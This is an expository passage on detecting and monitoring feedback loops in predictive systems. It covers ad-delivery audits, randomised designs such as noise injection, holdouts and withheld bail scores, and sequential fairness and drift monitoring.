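| 24 | 0% | 8% | 8 points | 49 points |

An auditor who looked only at week 6 would consider slower learning the more serious problem. By week 24, the gap from slower learning has almost closed, while the reinforcing loop has led to nearly every Black name getting the arrest version of the ad. Two early measurements could also mislead the auditor, because both gaps grow between weeks 3 and 6.

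Lambrecht and Tucker's evidence comes mostly from a single point in time. They downloaded the status of each name campaign at the end of the six weeks and did not keep the ads running until Google had scored the rare names too. It is reasonable to infer that the gap would have faded, since every ad that received a score received a low one, but they did not observe this.

The gap between common and rare names can last as long as advertisers keep launching new ads, even if the gap for each individual ad fades and doesn't reinforce itself. In the invented example, a bad ad survives about 3 weeks on average next to a common name and about 10 weeks next to a rare one. If advertisers launch one new bad ad every week, a common name will eventually have about 3 running at any time and a rare name about 10.

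Lambrecht and Tucker argue that a platform can treat two groups unequally even if it needs the same number of views from each to reject an ad. In their example, there are 300 Black people and 3,000 white people, and the system needs 100 people from each group to test an ad. A Black person then has a 33% chance of being one of them, and a white person has a 3% chance. They argue that fairness depends on these individual chances, a view they also find in legal scholarship. This seems right when the ad is harmful, since people in the smaller group are more likely to see it before the platform rejects it.

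They suggest that platforms could pool what they learn across groups, so they would not have to retest an ad on every rare name after it fails on common ones. Pooling works well when groups respond similarly, as they did to the government jobs ad. It could harm a minority that finds an ad useful when the majority does not, because the platform would remove the ad for everyone based on the majority's clicks.

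Slower learning fits one part of Sweeney's data well. On Google, she found about 44 Instant Checkmate ads per 100 Black-identifying names but only 5 per 100 white-identifying names. We would expect this gap if Google had already dropped many of the ads for more common names, although Instant Checkmate may also have bid differently for those names.

Slower learning is a less certain explanation for the wording of the ads. It would leave more arrest ads next to rare names if people clicked on those ads less than on neutral ones, so that Google was gradually phasing them out, whereas Sweeney's reinforcing loop requires that people clicked on them more. Instant Checkmate's click records could be used to check which is true, but neither study had them. Lambrecht and Tucker also acknowledge that the advertisers' own policies may have contributed to the pattern.

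### When the evidence appeared

Several of these audits became public within months of the ads they measured, much faster than the studies of recidivism scores. The names experiment took longer, with campaigns that ran in 2019 and a journal article that appeared in July 2024.

| Evidence | Dates | Finding | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeney | searches in September and October 2012, published January 2013 | "arrest" in 60% of one company's ads for Black-identifying names and 48% for white-identifying names on Reuters | disparity only |
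| Datta and colleagues | experiments in May and July 2014, first version August 2014 | 1,852 executive-job ads for male users and 318 for female users in May | gender setting to ads shown |
| Lambrecht and Tucker, STEM ad | first version October 2016, journal article 2019 | fewer women than men saw a gender-neutral ad | price competition to ads shown |
| Ali and colleagues | first version April 2019 | skew by sex and race from the start of delivery | ad content to predicted response to ads shown |
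| Imana and colleagues | published 2021 | skew by sex on Facebook between jobs with similar qualifications | disparity that qualifications do not explain |
| Lambrecht and Tucker, names | six weeks in 2019, published July 2024 | ads still eligible for 22% of Black names and 11% of white names | a balancing loop that works at different speeds, measured at one time |
| Dutch and French equality bodies | 2025 | sex discrimination in Facebook's delivery of job ads | disparity only |

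## Which experiments inside a running system can detect a loop?

Outside researchers could rarely tell whether one day's clicks on an ad changed its audience the next day. A platform could find out, because it controls its own predictions and can change some of them at random. The changes have to be random because tomorrow's prediction about a person usually resembles today's even without a loop. If a random change to today's prediction reappears in tomorrow's, there must be a loop.

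### Adding noise to predictions

*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) presents this method, which was developed at Google. Its example is a search engine that estimates how "newsy" each result is, partly from how often people click on it. The engine displays newsy results more prominently, which attracts more clicks and raises the next estimate. If engineers knew that this was the only route for feedback, they could switch off the prominent display for some searches and compare them with the rest. But in a large company, many systems use each other's outputs, and nobody knows all the routes.

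The method therefore starts from a definition that doesn't mention any route. It treats feedback as a difference between two potential outcomes, meaning what would happen under two versions of events when only one of them can occur:

feedback = ŷₜ₊₁[ŷₜ] − ŷₜ₊₁[∅]

ŷₜ is the prediction about a case in period *t*. The first term is the next prediction if the system publishes ŷₜ, and the second is the next prediction if the system never publishes any. In the simplest version, feedback is proportional to the published prediction, so raising today's prediction by 1 raises the next one by β. A positive β means a reinforcing loop and a negative β a balancing one. Estimating β takes four steps:

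1. Calculate the prediction for each case as usual.
2. Draw a small random number ν for each case, with an average of zero, and publish ŷₜ + ν instead of ŷₜ.
3. Calculate the next period's predictions.
4. Regress those predictions on the noise from step 2.

The regression gives an estimate of β and its standard error:

β̂ = Cov(next prediction, ν) / Var(ν)

standard error = σ / (σ_ν × √n)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the natural variation in the next predictions, σ_ν is the standard deviation of the noise, and *n* is the number of cases. Trends and recessions add to σ but can't bias the estimate, because they are unrelated to the noise. Analysts can reduce σ by first subtracting the value they would expect from today's prediction. Wager and colleagues extend the method to feedback that follows a curve or jumps at a cutoff.

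*Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager, 2015) describes how a loop could arise unplanned. One team builds a classifier that estimates whether a search has a commercial purpose, using the expected price of an ad click as an input. The team that serves ads hears about it and starts fetching more ads for searches that look commercial. More ads then compete for the space, clicks cost more, and the classifier rates the same searches as even more commercial. The first team may not know that anyone uses its predictions this way. If it gives other teams only the noisy version of its predictions, it will be able to detect the loop from a slope above zero.

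The pilot study in the 2013 paper was a simulation based on real records. The researchers took about 100,000 logged cases from a classifier the search engine was using, fitted the model on half and used the other half to simulate five periods. They added the feedback themselves, through half a dozen rules that increased certain inputs after a high prediction, and gave the noise a standard deviation of 0.1. The method recovered the shape of the feedback fairly well, even though the rules broke one of its assumptions. This is encouraging for the method, but it doesn't show whether the live search engine had a loop.

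### How small a loop the noise can reveal

Suppose the natural variation is 0.5, as in the paper's separate simulations, and the noise is 0.1, as in the pilot. Both are in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), so noise of 0.1 moves a prediction of 30% to about 28% or 32%. Suppose also that the true slope is 0.05. If that slope were the same for everyone, it would add 5% of the current gap between groups to the next gap.

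| | All cases | A small group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Standard error of the slope | 0.016 | 0.071 |
| True slope divided by standard error | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| Chance of detecting the slope | 89% | 11% |

The experiment can detect the loop overall but has little chance of detecting it in the small group. For an 80% chance, the platform would need about 78,000 cases from that group, or noise of about 0.4, which moves a prediction of 30% to 22% or 39%. Showing that the loop affects the small group differently from everyone else is even harder, because the two slopes would have to differ by about 0.2. An advertising platform can collect more cases by running the experiment for a few more weeks, but a county court can't.

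More noise makes the slope easier to estimate but the published predictions worse. Chamandy and colleagues simulated a year of weekly predictions, using the estimated slope to subtract the feedback. With natural variation of about 1, noise of 0.7 worked well. With noise of 0.1 the correction was erratic, and with 1.3 the early predictions were poor and the later ones did not make up for them.

Noise injection measures a whole loop, from one output to the next, but doesn't show which route the feedback took. It also assumes that the model stays fixed while its inputs change. If developers retrain the model on the results, noise in one person's prediction slightly changes the new model's predictions for everyone, and a regression that compares individuals won't detect that change.

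### Swapping predictions in a checkerboard

A sampling loop changes who uses a system, so the people who arrive later may not be the ones whose predictions received the noise. Gower-Winter and colleagues designed CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection for such changes. It temporarily replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern. For example, a lender could divide applicants into income bands, approve everyone in every other band and refuse the rest. It would swap the approved and refused bands after every 1,000 applications until the test ended. If approvals attract similar applicants, applications from each band should rise while the lender approves it and fall while the lender refuses it. A recession could also change who applies, but that change wouldn't reverse each time the lender swapped the bands.

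A trial is the period between two swaps. The analysis compares the first 100 cases in each trial with the last 100. For each class, such as people who would repay, it calculates how much the shares of correct and incorrect predictions changed. A Mann-Whitney test, which compares two sets of numbers by their ranks, then tests whether the changes in the correct share differ from the changes in the incorrect share by more than chance would explain.

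In simulations, longer trials detected more loops unless outside changes came more often than the swaps. False alarms occurred in up to 20% of runs, well above the test's 1% significance threshold. The researchers also added artificial feedback to three real datasets. The method detected nearly all but the weakest feedback in data on loans and drinking water, but none in credit card data, where only 0.172% of transactions were fraudulent. A group of people who gradually move from one band to another can also make the test give a wrong result.

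CheckerBoard has to run early, before the ordinary model has had its full effect. In one experiment, it detected the loop every time when it handled all the cases. When an ordinary cutoff model handled a quarter of them, the detection rate fell to 58%, and at half it fell to 4%. The cutoff model had quickly attracted the cases it favoured, and the mix of cases then stopped changing. Nobody has reported using CheckerBoard in a working system, and it requires deliberate mistakes. A platform might accept such mistakes when choosing ads, but a lender would have to refuse people it expects to repay.

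### Assigning predictions at random

To detect outcome loops, Gower-Winter and Krempl's *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes assigning each case a positive or negative prediction by coin toss, then comparing the outcomes. A model's own predictions wouldn't work for this comparison, because people with high scores reoffend more often than people with low scores even if nobody sees the scores. The test can be run before a model is built, so it is one of the few ways to check before deployment whether predictions influence outcomes, although somebody still has to act on the random predictions.

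If the outcome rates after the two predictions are r₀ and r₁, the paper estimates the number of cases needed for each as:

N = 3.84 × [2(r₀ + r₁) − (r₀ + r₁)²] / [2(r₀ − r₁)²]

For the invented court, where harsher treatment raised reoffending from 35% to 41%, the formula gives about 500 cases per prediction. With that many cases, an average result only just reaches significance, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 1,000 cases per prediction, or about 36,000 if the rates were 35% and 36%. Gower-Winter and Krempl call effects that are too small to detect with the available number of cases "regions of indistinguishability", and suggest that it may be inappropriate to deploy a model where such effects are possible and no other test is available.

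They found no dataset made for this purpose, so they used records from the fashion website ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items on the left, centre or right of the page at random. Treating position as the "prediction", they found an effect on clicks in the men's section but not the women's. The effect was so small that, with samples of 100,000, the test detected it only about half the time. This was mainly an exercise in using the test, since an item's position isn't a forecast about anyone. The test also assumes that a prediction affects everyone in much the same way. If it harmed some people and benefited others, the effects could cancel out. Nor does the test yet handle outcomes that take years to arrive.

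### Withholding a score at random

Courts are unlikely to give judges invented scores, but at least two US trials have randomly withheld real ones. Both used the Public Safety Assessment. In Dane County, Wisconsin, staff calculated the score for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed the first 1,891 cases. The judge released about 75% of defendants without requiring cash bail when given the score, and about 74% to 75% when not. The paper found some sign that the score widened a difference between men and women, but no substantial effect on racial differences. These results were preliminary, with one year of follow-up. The trial began in mid-2017, and *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues,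 2024) summarised the final report six and a half years later.

The score had a clearer effect in Utah. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 defendants in four counties. Judges released 23.6% of defendants without cash bail when they saw the score and 18.3% when they did not. Combining the paper's figures gives a two-year rearrest rate of about 17% with the score and 16% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

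The Utah trial is also well suited to detecting a complete loop because it assigned defendants, rather than cases, to have their scores shown to judges or hidden. People who were arrested again therefore stayed in the same group. The assessment relies mostly on criminal history, which an earlier bail decision can affect, so researchers could compare the later scores of the two groups. The average difference would be feedback as Wager and colleagues define it. The 2026 analysis doesn't make this comparison because it uses only each person's first arrest during the study. Calculating everyone's score on a fixed date would be better still, because people who get arrested again are a selected group.

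### Keeping a permanent holdout

A system may run for decades after a trial ends, so developers can keep testing it with a permanent holdout, a randomly chosen set of cases for which the people making decisions never see the system's output. Unlike noise injection, a holdout can detect a loop that works through retraining. If the invented court's developers trained one model on the holdout, which receives standard treatment, and another on everyone else, the two models would predict 35% and 41% for the same members of group A. A recession couldn't explain the six-point difference, because it would affect both sets of records.

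People who were scored but not treated cannot replace a holdout. They went untreated because somebody judged them safe, which is the selective labels problem again.

Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, calculate how large a holdout should be when its purpose is to supply clean data for retraining. Their main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, fewer of them become ill, and a model retrained on their records would underestimate the risk for similar women. The total cost of a holdout of *n* people in a population of *N* is:

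total cost = k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

k₁ is the average cost per person without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost with a score trained on *n* people, which falls as *n* grows. Suppose there are 400,000 pregnancies, and 2.5% of women become ill without a score compared with 2.2% with a perfect one. Suppose also that training on only *n* women adds 0.75/*n* to the 2.2%.

| Women in the holdout | Extra cases in the holdout | Extra cases among other women, from an imperfect score | Total |
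|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 299 | 302 |
| 5,000 | 15 | 59 | 74 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 29 | 59 |
| 20,000 | 60 | 14 | 74 |
| 50,000 | 150 | 5 | 155 |

The best holdout size here is 10,000. A holdout that is far too small does more damage than one that is somewhat too large. The best size grows with the square root of the population, so a population four times as large needs a holdout twice as large.

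For the real pre-eclampsia score, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimate an optimal holdout of 10,271 out of 400,000 pregnancies over five years, with a 90% interval of 8,103 to 12,438. This is only a rough guide because they had to imitate the original patient data, and because they state that aspirin reduces the risk by 37% but appear to use 63% in the calculation.

A holdout that is large enough for retraining may be too small to detect unfairness. Suppose a court holds out 10,000 defendants, half from each of two groups, and about 35% reoffend. Comparing them with a much larger number of other defendants gives an 80% chance of detecting a 2.7-point effect on the gap between the groups' reoffending rates. If only 500 of the 10,000 belong to the smaller group, the effect has to be about 6 points for the same chance of detection. The court could hold out a larger share of the smaller group,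 but then that group would more often go without whatever benefit the score brings.

Scores can also affect patients in the holdout. A doctor who sees scores every day may learn which patients tend to get high ones and treat held-out patients accordingly. Assigning whole hospitals to the holdout reduces this problem, but it makes the estimates less precise and may make the sample less representative.

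### Which links each design can test

Some of these designs follow a person all the way to their next score, while others stop at the treatment or the outcome.

| Design | What is random | Links it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Noise injection | a small change to each prediction | all three together, for a model that developers don't retrain |
| CheckerBoard | very little: a fixed pattern of predictions alternates | the first two together, through who arrives next |
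| Random predictions | whether a prediction is positive or negative | the first two together, through outcomes |
| Withholding a score | whether the decision maker sees it | output to treatment, and treatment to people or records; all three if researchers compare later scores |
| Permanent holdout | whether the system can affect a case | the same, plus retraining if developers train separate models |
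| Existing cutoffs | nothing, but people close to the cutoff should be alike | output to treatment, and treatment to people or records; all three if researchers compare later scores |
| Judge assignment | which judge hears a case | treatment to people or records |

### Is it acceptable to randomise?

These experiments can seriously harm people. Someone whose score crosses a cutoff because of random noise could spend weeks in jail, and someone in a medical holdout could miss a treatment that the score would have prompted. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that avoiding holdouts also harms people, because everyone then receives scores from a model that gets worse with each update. This argument is strong if the harm to each held-out person is small, but, as they acknowledge, it fails where going without a score is unacceptable for even one person.

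Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, compare two models to show when a holdout might be acceptable. SPARRA, used in Scotland, predicts emergency hospital admissions over the next year. Family doctors treat its score as one consideration among many, so withholding it is unlikely to cause immediate harm, and a holdout could be defensible. The Epic Sepsis Model recalculates hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff, who may have to act at once. Chislett and colleagues consider a holdout there a gross violation of research ethics, even with consent. A model with urgent consequences is also likely to have a large effect on its own data, so holdouts are least acceptable for the models that most need them for retraining. Fybish and Susnjak also note that holdouts would be difficult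 for their readmission and mortality models.

Asking for volunteers would respect people's choices, but volunteers differ from everyone else, and a model trained on them may be less accurate for groups that rarely volunteer. A staggered launch is often a better compromise. Chislett and colleagues cite a trial in Wales in which general practices received a model for emergency admissions in stages, in random order. The practices still waiting for the model serve as a holdout, and nobody has to go without it permanently.

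For bail, the case for withholding scores depends on whether the scores help defendants. The early Dane County results suggest that withholding them did defendants little harm. In Utah, about 5 in every 100 defendants whose scores were withheld had to post cash bail or stay in jail, when they would have avoided both if judges had seen their scores. Withholding scores harmed those defendants, but the trial also provided the evidence that the score made judges more lenient.

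Courts can limit the harm from randomising by doing it only near a cutoff. Kentucky's old formula labelled defendants high risk at 14 points. A court using it could have randomised the label for people with 13 or 14 points, whose predicted risks barely differ, and kept the formula's label for everyone else. It could also have randomised only among people with 14 points, giving some of them the lower label, so that no defendant faced a harsher recommendation than the formula gave. But only a fraction of defendants would have contributed data, and the result might not hold for people with 5 points or 25.

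Instead of adding randomisation, researchers can sometimes use existing cutoffs, as Virginia's data allowed, or the near-random assignment of judges. Neither method changes any decisions. However, a simple comparison at Kentucky's cutoff would mix the effect of the label with that of the extra felony convictions just above the cutoff. Randomising the label would have separated the two effects. Judge assignment avoids that problem, but it can't show how much of the detention the score caused.

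## What can be learned by monitoring without experiments?

An organisation that can't randomise anything can still monitor the data its system produces. Some of these data are available almost at once, such as the scores, the decisions that follow them and the mix of people who apply. Others depend on outcomes, so they arrive only when an outcome window closes. For a bail score with a two-year window, the difference looks like this:

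| What an analyst can monitor | Needs outcomes? | When it is available | What a change could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores and selection rates by group | no | the same day | the model has changed, or the people or their records have |
| Decisions that follow each score | no | after the hearing | judges follow the score more or less than before |
| Records of people who return to court | no | at the next assessment | an earlier decision may have added to the record |
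| Calibration and error rates by group | yes | after two years | the scores no longer match what people do |

Selection rates are available sooner than outcomes, and they can sometimes reveal effects of a loop that a calibration check would miss. In the invented example where a loop damaged the prospects of 100 people in group A, the scores stayed perfectly calibrated while the gap in selection rates grew from 30 to 40 percentage points. Someone monitoring selection rates would have noticed the growing gap, but would have needed outcomes to tell whether those 100 people had become more likely to reoffend or had only acquired worse records.

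### Tracking a gap while the system runs

Runtime monitoring means checking a system's behaviour during use, one event at a time. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) applies it to gaps that change because of the system's own decisions. Its main example is a version of Liu and colleagues' lending model in which repaying a loan raises a credit score by 1 point, defaulting lowers it by 1, and a refusal leaves it unchanged.

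At each step, the monitor receives the applicant's group and credit score, the bank's decision, and whether the borrower repaid. It doesn't need to know how the bank decides or why people default. It does need a *change function*, a rule for how much each event shifts the group's average score. In a group of N people, one repaid loan raises the average by 1/N and one default lowers it by 1/N. The estimate for each group is:

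current average = mean of (each observed score − change before that applicant) + total change so far

Suppose a group's 1,000 members take out 5,000 loans, repay 2,000 and default on 3,000. The total change in their average score is (2,000 − 3,000) / 1,000 = −1 point. If the average started at 6.2, it is now 5.2. A plain average of all 5,000 observed scores would be about 5.7 if the decline was steady, because it mixes old scores with new ones. To avoid this, the monitor converts each score into an estimate of the starting average and then applies the total change.

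The margin of error for a group, after *t* of its applicants, is:

margin = c × √(2 × ln(2/δ) / t)

Here c is the top of the scale and δ is the accepted chance of error. With scores from 0 to 10 and 5,000 applicants per group, the margin is 0.42 points for each group and 0.84 for the gap between them, at 95% confidence. With 20,000 applicants per group, both margins halve. In simulated lending histories, the monitor's output matched the true gap throughout, and each update took about 3 microseconds.

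All of this uncertainty is about the starting average. The growth of the gap since launch has no margin of error, because the monitor calculates it directly from the change function. The monitor is therefore very sensitive to a growing gap, but only if the change function is right. If a default actually lowered a score by 1.5 points, the group's average would have fallen by 2.5 points instead of 1, and the reported margin of error would not reflect the mistake. An analyst could check for this by plotting the converted scores over time, which should stay level if the change function is correct.

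The method therefore assumes that we already know one link of the loop, how treatment changes a person's records. That is reasonable where a published formula determines the change, as with Kentucky's old bail score. But no formula gives the amount by which a jail term raises someone's chance of reoffending. Henzinger and colleagues also assume that the monitor receives each borrower's repayment outcome immediately, which leaves out the measurement delay that makes real loops hard to detect.

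Even perfect records of a system's past reveal little about its long-run behaviour without some assumption about how it changes. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, prove this with a system that has refused everyone so far. It might go on doing so or start accepting everyone tomorrow, and the data to date would be the same in either case. A wrong assumption can be worse than none. Suppose a lender alternates between long periods of approving 90% of a group and equally long periods of approving 10%. A monitor that assumed a constant rate would report with high confidence that the long-run rate was near 90% or 10%, when it is actually 50%.

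### Why a weekly test raises false alarms

A standard significance test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time someone runs it. If no gap exists and a court tests each week's new cases for one, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵² = 93%. If each test instead uses all the cases so far, the chance is lower because the tests share cases, but it still reaches about 32% after 50 tests and keeps rising.

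Sequential tests control the chance of a false alarm over the whole period, however often anyone looks. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe one in which an imaginary gambler bets that a model is unfair. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on pairs of people, one from each group:

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (A's label − B's label)]

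A label is 1 for "high risk" and 0 otherwise, and the gambler must choose the stake, λ, before seeing the pair. With a stake of 0.1, wealth rises by 10% if only the person from group A is labeled high risk, falls by 10% if only the person from group B is, and otherwise stays the same. If both groups have the same selection rate, the gambler can't expect to make money. By Ville's inequality, the chance that wealth ever reaches 20 times its starting value is then at most 1 in 20. An auditor who raises an alarm at that level therefore has a false alarm rate of at most 5%, no matter how many times they look.

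If the model labels 35% of group A and 30% of group B high risk, this gambler reaches 20 after about 1,070 pairs on average, and has about an 80% chance of doing so within 1,500. A one-off test needs about 1,400 people per group for the same chance, so being able to check every week requires only about 100 more people per group here. The difference would be larger in practice, because 0.1 happens to be close to the best stake for a 5-point gap. Chugg and colleagues' method doesn't require the auditor to know the best stake, because it adjusts the stake after each pair. It also works when developers retrain the model during the audit.

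An auditor looking for a feedback loop needs to know whether a gap is growing, not just whether one exists. The same method can test whether a gap exceeds a chosen tolerance, so a court could set the tolerance at the 5-point gap it had at launch. If the gap then grew to 7 points, the method would need roughly 6,600 pairs on average to raise an alarm, assuming the court knew the launch gap exactly.

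The runtime monitor for lending has a weaker guarantee. At any chosen moment, its interval has at least a 95% chance of being right, but over an endless run it will almost surely be wrong at least once. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, adds monitors whose intervals hold at all moments simultaneously, but only for systems whose underlying probabilities stay fixed. Under the formulas that Cano and colleagues give for a constant rate, the margin after 10,000 decisions is 1.4 percentage points for a single moment and 3.1 points for all moments. An organisation that checks its monitor every day needs the wider interval, despite the considerable loss of precision.

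Small groups cause false alarms even without repeated testing. Under the four-fifths rule from US employment practice, an auditor flags a group if its selection rate is below 80% of another group's. Suppose the true rate is 50% for everyone, and one group has only 20 applicants a week. By chance alone, its observed rate will fall below 40% in about 13% of weeks, or about seven times a year. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues for replacing fixed thresholds with tests that adapt to group size, using Bayesian methods for the smallest groups. Ferrara also proposes stating the smallest disparity that an audit could detect in each group. This would stop people from taking the lack of an alarm as evidence of fairness when the group is too small for the audit to detect a disparity.

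### What a drift alarm leaves open

A well-designed alarm establishes that something has probably changed, but not why. In the invented court, at least three explanations fit the rise in group A's reoffending rate from 35% to 41%:

| | The treatment did it | A recession did it | Each did half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate under harsher treatment (observed) | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| Rate under standard treatment at the same time (never observed) | 35% | 41% | 38% |
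| Effect of the treatment | 6 points | 0 points | 3 points |

More data would make the first row more precise and leave the second row empty. A holdout would fill it in.

An auditor can rule out a change in the model as the explanation for a growing gap between groups with fairly few queries. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) describes an audit that queries a deployed classifier on a fixed pool of cases, one at a time, and aims to reach a reliable decision with as few queries as possible. If an auditor repeated such an audit and the gap grew in live decisions but not in the pool, the model would be treating the same cases as before, so the people or their records must have changed. Auditing only the pool could miss a loop completely, because a points formula that stays the same gives the same answers for the pool every year, even while earlier decisions add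 convictions to real defendants' records.

A monitoring alarm can have several possible causes. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery, then replayed the records of later patients as if the hospital had been monitoring it. Monitoring began in mid-December 2019. The alarm came in late 2020, and the chart suggested that the change had started in May. The researchers list three possible causes: the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed who was having surgery, and the virus had affected patients' health. The model could not have caused the change, because no clinician had acted on its predictions. If the hospital had been using the model, its influence on treatment would have been a fourth possible cause, and the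 alarm alone would not have shown which one was responsible.

Retraining can also delay or prevent an alarm. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, it delayed the typical alarm by 80 patients after a large change. After a small change, the monitor raised an alarm in fewer than half of the runs with retraining, often because the model had adapted before the monitor had enough data. A developer who only wants accurate predictions would count this as a success, but anyone looking for a feedback loop has another reason to keep the original model running.

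### Monitoring models that trigger treatment

If doctors give extra treatment to patients with high risk scores to prevent the predicted event, a hospital could monitor only the patients who received standard care, because the extra treatment did not alter their outcomes. But these patients mostly have low scores, so their average outcome changes whenever doctors change who gets the extra treatment.

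The 2022 study by Feng and colleagues avoids this by comparing untreated patients with the *same* score over time. The comparison is valid under either of two conditions:

- **No hidden reasons for treatment.** Among patients with the same score and the same recorded characteristics, those whom doctors treat would have had the same risk without treatment as those whom they don't.
- **A constant bias.** Doctors may use information that nobody records, but its effect on the comparison stays the same over time.

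For example, suppose patients with a score of 30% really have a 30% risk, but doctors notice and treat the sickest ones, so the untreated patients have a risk of 25%. If that figure later rises to 32%, the risk of all patients with that score has risen by 7 points, provided the doctors still select patients in the same way.

To detect such a rise, the researchers use a cumulative sum (CUSUM). In simple terms, it adds up, from every possible starting date, the differences between actual and expected outcomes, and raises an alarm when the largest total crosses a limit. Small deviations in the same direction accumulate, while random ones tend to cancel out.

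This monitor can become less effective when doctors trust the model. In one simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, and the model then became inaccurate mainly for high-risk patients. Almost none of those patients remained in the untreated data, so the monitor raised an alarm much later than it did when doctors ignored the model. A feedback loop that works through treatment is likely to be strongest for these same high-risk patients.

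The method also removes the effect of treatment from the data instead of measuring it, so by itself it can't detect a loop that runs through treatment. If doctors had no hidden reasons for treatment, comparing treated and untreated patients with the same score would estimate the second link. For example, if patients with a score of 30% had a readmission rate of 30% without follow-up care and 20% with it, the estimated effect would be a reduction of 10 percentage points. Fybish and Susnjak note in their 2026 survey that causal monitoring in general depends on whether the data can identify the model's effect. No amount of monitoring data can confirm that doctors had no hidden reasons.

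Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compare several ways to monitor a model of hospital readmission. They consider three criteria, from loosest to strictest:

1. The model's positive and negative predictions are right often enough on average.
2. They are right often enough within each of several chosen subgroups.
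3. The predicted risks are not too extreme for any subgroup.

The researchers tested each criterion with ordinary hospital data and with data in which chance partly determined who got a follow-up appointment. They also tested a naive monitor that ignored the model's effect on treatment. In each of 12 simulated settings, the relationship between patients' characteristics and readmission changed abruptly after 500 patients.

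The naive monitor was the fastest to detect a change that affected everyone, but among the slowest in other settings. Its speed in the first case came partly from the model's influence on treatment, which had already made the predictions look worse. Of the monitors that accounted for treatment, the third criterion was consistently the most reliable. This is encouraging for fairness, because that criterion protects small subgroups and also gave the best early warning for the model as a whole. However, it can raise an alarm about a model that was slightly miscalibrated for some subgroup from the beginning.

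Randomising treatment had mixed effects. It sped up detection when the change affected patients with follow-up appointments, who were less common in the ordinary data, but slowed it down when the change affected patients without them. It made little difference for the third criterion. The first two criteria depend more on randomisation because they use weights to make up for missing patients. If doctors arrange follow-up for 90% of high-risk patients, each one without it is counted as ten, and a few unusual cases can dominate the result.

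Careful passive monitoring did better than a simple drift alarm in these simulations, but they measured how quickly a monitor detects a loss of accuracy in a model, not whether it can identify a feedback loop.

### Early indicators for each link

A loop can widen a gap in outcomes only after passing through its links, so an organisation could monitor the links directly. The four indicators below are proposals based on how loops work, and they are untested as early warnings of an unfair loop. The first has some indirect support, since one of Feng and colleagues' 2023 procedures includes monitoring changes in doctors' treatment decisions.

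| Indicator, by group | Link | Other possible causes of a change |
|---|---|---|
| How often staff follow the score | output to treatment | new laws, new staff, different cases |
| Change in the same person's score | treatment to records, and records to later output | ageing, new offences, changes in policing |
| Share of new labels that depend on past decisions | changed data to later output, through retraining | new rules for recording outcomes |
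| Rate of leaving | treatment to people | price, competitors, moving house |

An agency can measure how often staff follow the score as soon as they start making decisions with it. Simple agreement overstates the score's influence, because a judge would often have made the same decision without it. Comparing decisions before and after launch is more informative. Kentucky's 2011 recommendations raised the chance of avoiding money bail by about 8 percentage points more for white defendants than for Black defendants. Detecting a difference of that size takes about 1,100 people per group before the change and as many after it. The data in Albright's study contain about 4,700 cases a month, so even if only a tenth of the defendants were Black, three months of cases after the change would probably have been enough to detect the difference, which researchers first reported in 2018.

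The indicator needs to run continuously because people's responses change. Feng and colleagues cite research on TREWS, a hospital sepsis alert system, in which clinicians' willingness to engage with an alert depended on their previous experience with the system.

Monitoring can track changes in the same person's score between assessments, but the average change mixes the loop's effect with everything else that happens to people, so it helps to separate the points by origin. Suppose scores rise by an average of 1 point in group A and 0.6 in group B. If convictions that followed pretrial detention account for 0.5 points in group A and 0.1 in group B, they account for the entire 0.4-point difference between the groups. These figures are upper limits on the loop's effect through such convictions, because some of the detained people would have been convicted even if released, and judges would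 have detained some of them even without seeing a score. As in a trial, the analyst should score everyone on a fixed date.

**Monitoring can show what share of labels depends on past decisions.** A bank can count how many of its "fraud" labels come from applications that its own model blocked, and a police force can count how many recorded crimes its patrols discovered. The dependence is subtler in hospitals, where Feng and colleagues warn that staff may be more likely to readmit an emergency patient whom the model had rated high-risk. The share matters because a gap can grow less when more of the data come from outside the loop. In the earlier example of models that exaggerate a gap by 20% each round, the gap grows without limit only if more than about 83% of the labels pass through the loop. A share that rises from 50% to 75% over several versions of a model would therefore be a warning,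 even if no disparity had grown yet.

Monitoring how quickly each group leaves can give an early sign of an unfair feedback loop. In the voice assistant loop, which Henzinger and colleagues also describe, that sign would be non-native speakers leaving faster than others. If 2% of one group and 3% of another leave each month, 62% of the first group and 48% of the second will remain after two years. With about 3,800 users per group, a company would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in the first month. This indicator suits online services and lenders better than courts, since defendants can't choose to stop being scored.

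Staff may begin to follow a score more closely for one group, after which that group's records worsen and its later scores rise. Seeing these changes in that order makes a feedback loop more plausible than seeing any one of them alone. It doesn't prove a loop, because a new policing policy could produce all three, but it would give the organisation a specific reason to run a holdout or add noise to its predictions.

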